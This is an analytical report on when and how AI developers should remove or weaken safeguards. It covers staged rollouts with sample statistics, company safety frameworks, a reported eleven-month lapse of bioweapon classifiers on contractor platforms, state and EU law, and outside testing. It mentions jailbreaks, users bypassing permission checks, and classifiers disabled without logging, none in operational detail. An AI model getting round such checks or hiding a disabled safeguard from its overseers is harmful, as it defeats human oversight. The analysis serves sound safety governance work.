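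The developer should write down in advance what would lead it to restore the safeguard, because after an incident people can easily find reasons to call it exceptional, particularly when users like the new arrangement. A usable condition specifies a kind of harm and how many cases within what period would bring the safeguard back. The developer also has to keep the old safeguard in working order until the last stage is over.

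The first stage may have too few sessions to trigger the condition for restoring the safeguard. Suppose serious harm normally happens once in 10,000 sessions, and removing the safeguard doubles the rate. In a stage of 30,000 sessions, the expected count is about three cases with the safeguard and six without it. A rule that restores the safeguard after six cases would detect the doubling only about 55% of the time, and would give a false alarm about 8% of the time if removal had no effect. In 300,000 sessions, the expected counts are 30 and 60. A rule set at 45 cases would detect the doubling about 98% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

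Auto mode can be reversed automatically on a small scale, as Claude Code returns to manual approval when the classifier keeps blocking actions. Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, but its announcement of the new default does not give a rate of harm at which manual approval would become the default again. After incidents involving a model built for long-running tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on those tests made the model's behaviour safer in real use.

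Removing a safeguard in stages, from one group of users at a time, gives strong evidence only about harm that appears quickly and that the developer can tolerate a few times. An attacker may not be in the first group, or may wait until the safeguard is gone for everyone. If the safeguard exists to prevent a pathogen's release, one failure in the first stage is a disaster that restoring the safeguard does not undo.

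### How high to set the bar

Severity and reversibility both affect how much evidence a developer should require, and a harm can rank high on one but not the other. An outage at a large company is severe but temporary, while a leaked trade secret may do moderate but permanent damage. The scale Anthropic used to grade harm in real Claude Code sessions combines the two, from 0 for a fully reversible change in the local workspace to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

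The evidence needed to remove a safeguard grows with the cost of the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 per session in delay and lost work. Removing it is worthwhile if the added chance of harm per session, multiplied by the cost of that harm, is less than $1. By the rule of three, the number of harm-free sessions needed to show this is about three times the cost of the harm divided by the saving per session.

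| Cost of the harm | Largest added risk worth accepting | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

For a harm that costs billions of dollars, no developer could run enough test sessions to measure the risk directly, and attackers would not behave like random trials. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers can instead estimate the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards. They combine test results with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how hard they would try, then vary the assumptions to see which matter most. If the estimate changes greatly with a number nobody knows, the safeguard should stay, because the developer can still remove it later.

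There is also a good argument for a lower bar. Developers often add safeguards in a hurry, without much evidence that they work, as Anthropic and OpenAI both had to do in the summer of 2026. If removing a safeguard always takes far more proof than adding it did, safeguards will pile up whether or not they help. Keeping a safeguard also harms people, such as the security team that cannot get help finding a flaw before an attacker does. If removing a safeguard risks only small, reversible harm, removing it is the quickest way to get the evidence, so a developer doesn't need data from 30,000 sessions before deleting a rule about code comments.

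Replacing a safeguard that barely works should also require less evidence, because the replacement only has to be safer than what people actually do. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Holding back auto mode until it matched a careful human reviewer would have left many of them with no review. This is a reason to replace a failing safeguard sooner, even where the possible harm is severe, but not to remove it without a replacement, since a filter that catches only a tenth of attempts to make a weapon still catches some of them.

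## Who decides, who is told, and how lapses are found

At present, the developer nearly always judges whether the evidence for loosening a safeguard is good enough. It also gathers that evidence, and loosening a safeguard tends to please its customers. Anthropic built auto mode, ran or commissioned the tests that supported it, and chose when to make it the default. It also narrowed Fable's biology filter without publishing how many harmful requests the new version missed.

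Each leading developer publishes a policy on severe risks, which is the closest thing to public rules for such decisions. These policies cover catastrophes, so they have little bearing on auto mode, where the usual danger is something like a deleted database. Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for cybersecurity. The blogger Zvi (2026) found it odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company still leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. So when Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, it loosened a safeguard that its main safety policy barely covers.

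### What the company policies allow

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. None sets out a procedure for retiring a safeguard or the evidence needed to do so. They differ most in who has the final say.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
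|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision on risk | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO, or someone the CEO designates | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Role of the board | Hears afterwards; must approve some decisions | Can review and reverse decisions | Not covered in the governance section |
| Changes to the policy | Board approves | Company leadership approves | "Corporate governance bodies" review |
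| Who is told | Public, with redactions; at least 200 staff see everything | Public, for major releases; staff can request a summary | Government, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |

Anthropic comes closest to setting a minimum level of protection. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The details may change as long as the protection doesn't get weaker. Anthropic could therefore replace one classifier with a better one, but it would have to amend the policy to stop using classifiers altogether. The board must approve any amendment, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect.

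Smaller changes get less scrutiny. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers its models pose and the safeguards against them. The company must then follow the practices it described or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Because a report may leave out the 30 days before its publication, the public might not learn of a change until about seven months after it happened.

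OpenAI has to reassess a model when a significant change in how people can use it makes the earlier safeguards report out of date. Removing a major filter would presumably count, although OpenAI's examples are changes such as releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who review the evidence, can only make recommendations. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI promises to review safeguards when it has evidence that they are failing, but makes no similar promise about safeguards that are no longer needed.

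Google DeepMind is the most open about lowering requirements. If a model sets off an early warning but still seems far from the dangerous level, the company can move the alert threshold. It also accepts weaker mitigations where people have rarely tried to misuse similar models, though the mitigations may be the reason such attempts were rare. A review of the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

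Companies have already used their freedom to lower requirements. In May 2025, the month it first deployed models with its stronger biological safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote in the accompanying security standard. The standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that its main worry was large numbers of users getting past the filters, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal a model.

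Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. The next version of its policy allowed six months, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. That may well be right, but a company that had missed a deadline would also be tempted to reach that conclusion.

Developers can also change the thresholds. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The test is now whether a model can replace the scarce experts such a project would need. Zvi thinks this is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries that Anthropic is no longer looking at other routes to the same weapon. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the release, but it is a reason an outsider might want a say in such changes.

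### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

A developer may conclude that its safeguards no longer do much good because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If another company releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other company.

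The last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stops 40%. OpenAI could drop to 50% and still meet the condition by being more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall danger would prevent this, and OpenAI makes that assessment itself. A second weakly guarded model can also add to the danger. For example, testers produced working exploits by combining Fable 5.1 with a weaker model.

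Google DeepMind treats other companies' models as one factor among several in release decisions. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similarly capable public model has few mitigations. It does not require itself to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the rival.

Anthropic requires more approval than usual when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to warn the public.

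Competition has shaped Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to doing the latter alone. It reasons that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

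In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He grants that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. A revisable commitment still has some force, because the company has to explain any revision in public. But it gives the least protection when competition is fiercest, because that is when a developer has the most reason to revise it.

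### OpenAI's rewrite of its framework

OpenAI's rules fell behind its models in the summer of 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it said it would change the framework, but two weeks later it rated Astra as Critical under the old version.

The press described a more drastic change than OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework and bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment,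 and that it intended to involve outside organisations.

All of this points towards stricter rules. But OpenAI can also loosen its framework by the same route, on a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by leadership, so much depends on the staff who supply the evidence. The status of those staff is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

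### The safeguards users could not see

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with some safeguards that users could not see. It made them visible and apologised the same month, but warned that false positives might rise.

Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade. An attacker who sees a block knows to reword the request, while one who gets a quietly weakened answer may not realise that anything happened. But honest users also can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or from a safeguard, so they can't report a mistake or take the question elsewhere. Even if disclosure brings more wrongful blocks, users can at least recognise them and complain.

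If users don't know that a safeguard exists, they won't notice when the developer removes it, and neither will most outside researchers. A developer can disclose that a classifier exists, what it covers and when that coverage changes, while keeping its details secret from attackers.

### Eleven months without a classifier

A safeguard can also lapse without anyone deciding to retire it. Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 that the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated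 around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off blocking, which might be reasonable for a small group of trusted staff, but on these platforms it applied to contractors vetted by outside vendors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less expert attackers it plans for. Someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have gained access by taking a job at one of these vendors.

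The flag also switched off logging, so flagged exchanges never reached any review system, and staff watching the usual records would have seen nothing wrong. Anyone looking for the problem would have had to check the raw transcripts. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users if access controls and monitoring replaced the usual protection, but the contractor platforms had weak vetting and no monitoring.

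Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the gap, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the models' defences. Finding only 62 such transcripts in 133 million exchanges suggests that few contractors went looking for dangerous help. The count is not exact, because a model reading transcripts can miss a disguised request.

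Anthropic had published its previous Risk Report in February, while the classifiers were off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that after the discovery Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The February estimate had relied on a safeguard that was missing from a large part of the traffic, so better evidence about how well the classifier worked would not have corrected it.

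Simpler checks might have caught the disabled classifier. A developer can compare the number of exchanges a model handled with the number its classifier judged. If a platform handled millions of exchanges and the classifier judged none, something is wrong. This works only if the two counts come from separate systems, because the flag that disabled the classifier also disabled its records. A developer can also send a harmless imitation of a forbidden request through every route to the model, including those that only staff and contractors use, and confirm that something blocks it. Neither check requires the developer to judge whether the safeguard is still worth having.

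### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives these company documents some legal weight. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer must review the framework every year. It can make material changes without anyone's permission, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after making them.

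Whether a company must justify a change depends largely on which document counts as its framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework still governs practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also covers the Californian law in a separate compliance framework. A company organised this way could probably weaken a voluntary promise without triggering the duty to justify changes to its compliance framework.

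The law would also have done little about the missing classifiers. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the statute defines these mainly by death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer. A classifier that is off without causing harm doesn't obviously qualify. The statute also bans materially false statements about compliance with a framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that honestly believes its classifiers are running is therefore unlikely to violate the ban by saying so.

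New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York modelled the final version closely on California's law, so a developer that already publishes and justifies its changes in California should have little to add on that point in New York.

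Developers voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office each update to their framework within five business days of confirming it, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. They must also update their report on a model when they have grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, they must finish the new risk assessment before they put the changed model on the European market.

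Only the European rule among these requires the analysis to come first. But the Code refers to changes to a model, and a classifier is a separate system that a developer can change without changing the model. Removing a classifier could still undermine the original case for accepting the risk, but a developer eager to ship might read the rule as not covering that change.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law, signed in July, as the first in any US state to require such audits. They could catch a lapse like Anthropic's if auditors test running systems. An auditor who only read Anthropic's policies and risk reports in February 2026 would have found a description of classifiers that sounded adequate.

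Until then, outsiders often have to ask companies about lapses. In a follow-up letter after the summer's break-ins, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about whether it had told governments, victims or the public about certain events. The office also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that its three disclosed incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

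### Approval from outside, and the developers' reply

Some developers accept part of the case for outside approval. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

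The reason is partly commercial pressure and partly people's habit of finding good reasons for what they already want to do. Zvi expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold. He wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule when a release is pending, and thinks companies should sometimes accept the drawbacks of a rule that has come to look silly. He doesn't want rules that can never be relaxed, because then nobody would dare to write strict ones.

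Outside review is still largely optional. Anthropic must get one only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research *and* the public version omits information a reader would need. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, but had not done so for the August report, and Zvi thinks it should next time. When METR reviewed part of the February report, it read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It found the reasoning inadequate but had no power to delay anything.

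The developers' best argument for making these decisions themselves is that they can act quickly. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic had Fable 5 back in service with a new classifier within three weeks. Requiring an outside body to approve every change to a safeguard would delay improvements as well as removals. There are also few people who could review the changes. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review, and calls its own arrangements an experiment.

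Fixed rules also become outdated. Anthropic's first policy listed specific tests and controls, and the company later dropped many of them because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. A regulator's list would have the same problem and would probably be harder to amend. Outside decisions can also be too broad. In June, the US imposed export controls over what Anthropic considered a minor jailbreak, and every user lost access to Fable 5 as a result.

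These are good arguments against requiring outside approval for every adjustment. They are much weaker for a safeguard against mass death, where a few weeks' delay in loosening it does little harm by comparison. A compromise that required approval only for weakening safeguards would be difficult to apply, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a change will weaken them. Retraining a classifier usually strengthens it in some ways and weakens it in others, as Apollo Research's retest of auto mode showed.

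An outside body could settle this by testing results instead of approving designs. It would keep a secret set of harmful requests and set a minimum share the classifier must catch. The developer could then change its classifier as often as it liked, provided each new version passed. The test might take hours instead of months, and the developer would not have to reveal how the classifier works. The body would have to keep adding new attacks, since a fixed set becomes easier to pass over time even if the classifier doesn't improve. It would also have to send the requests through contractor and staff platforms as well as the public product, because someone may have switched the classifier off on some of them.
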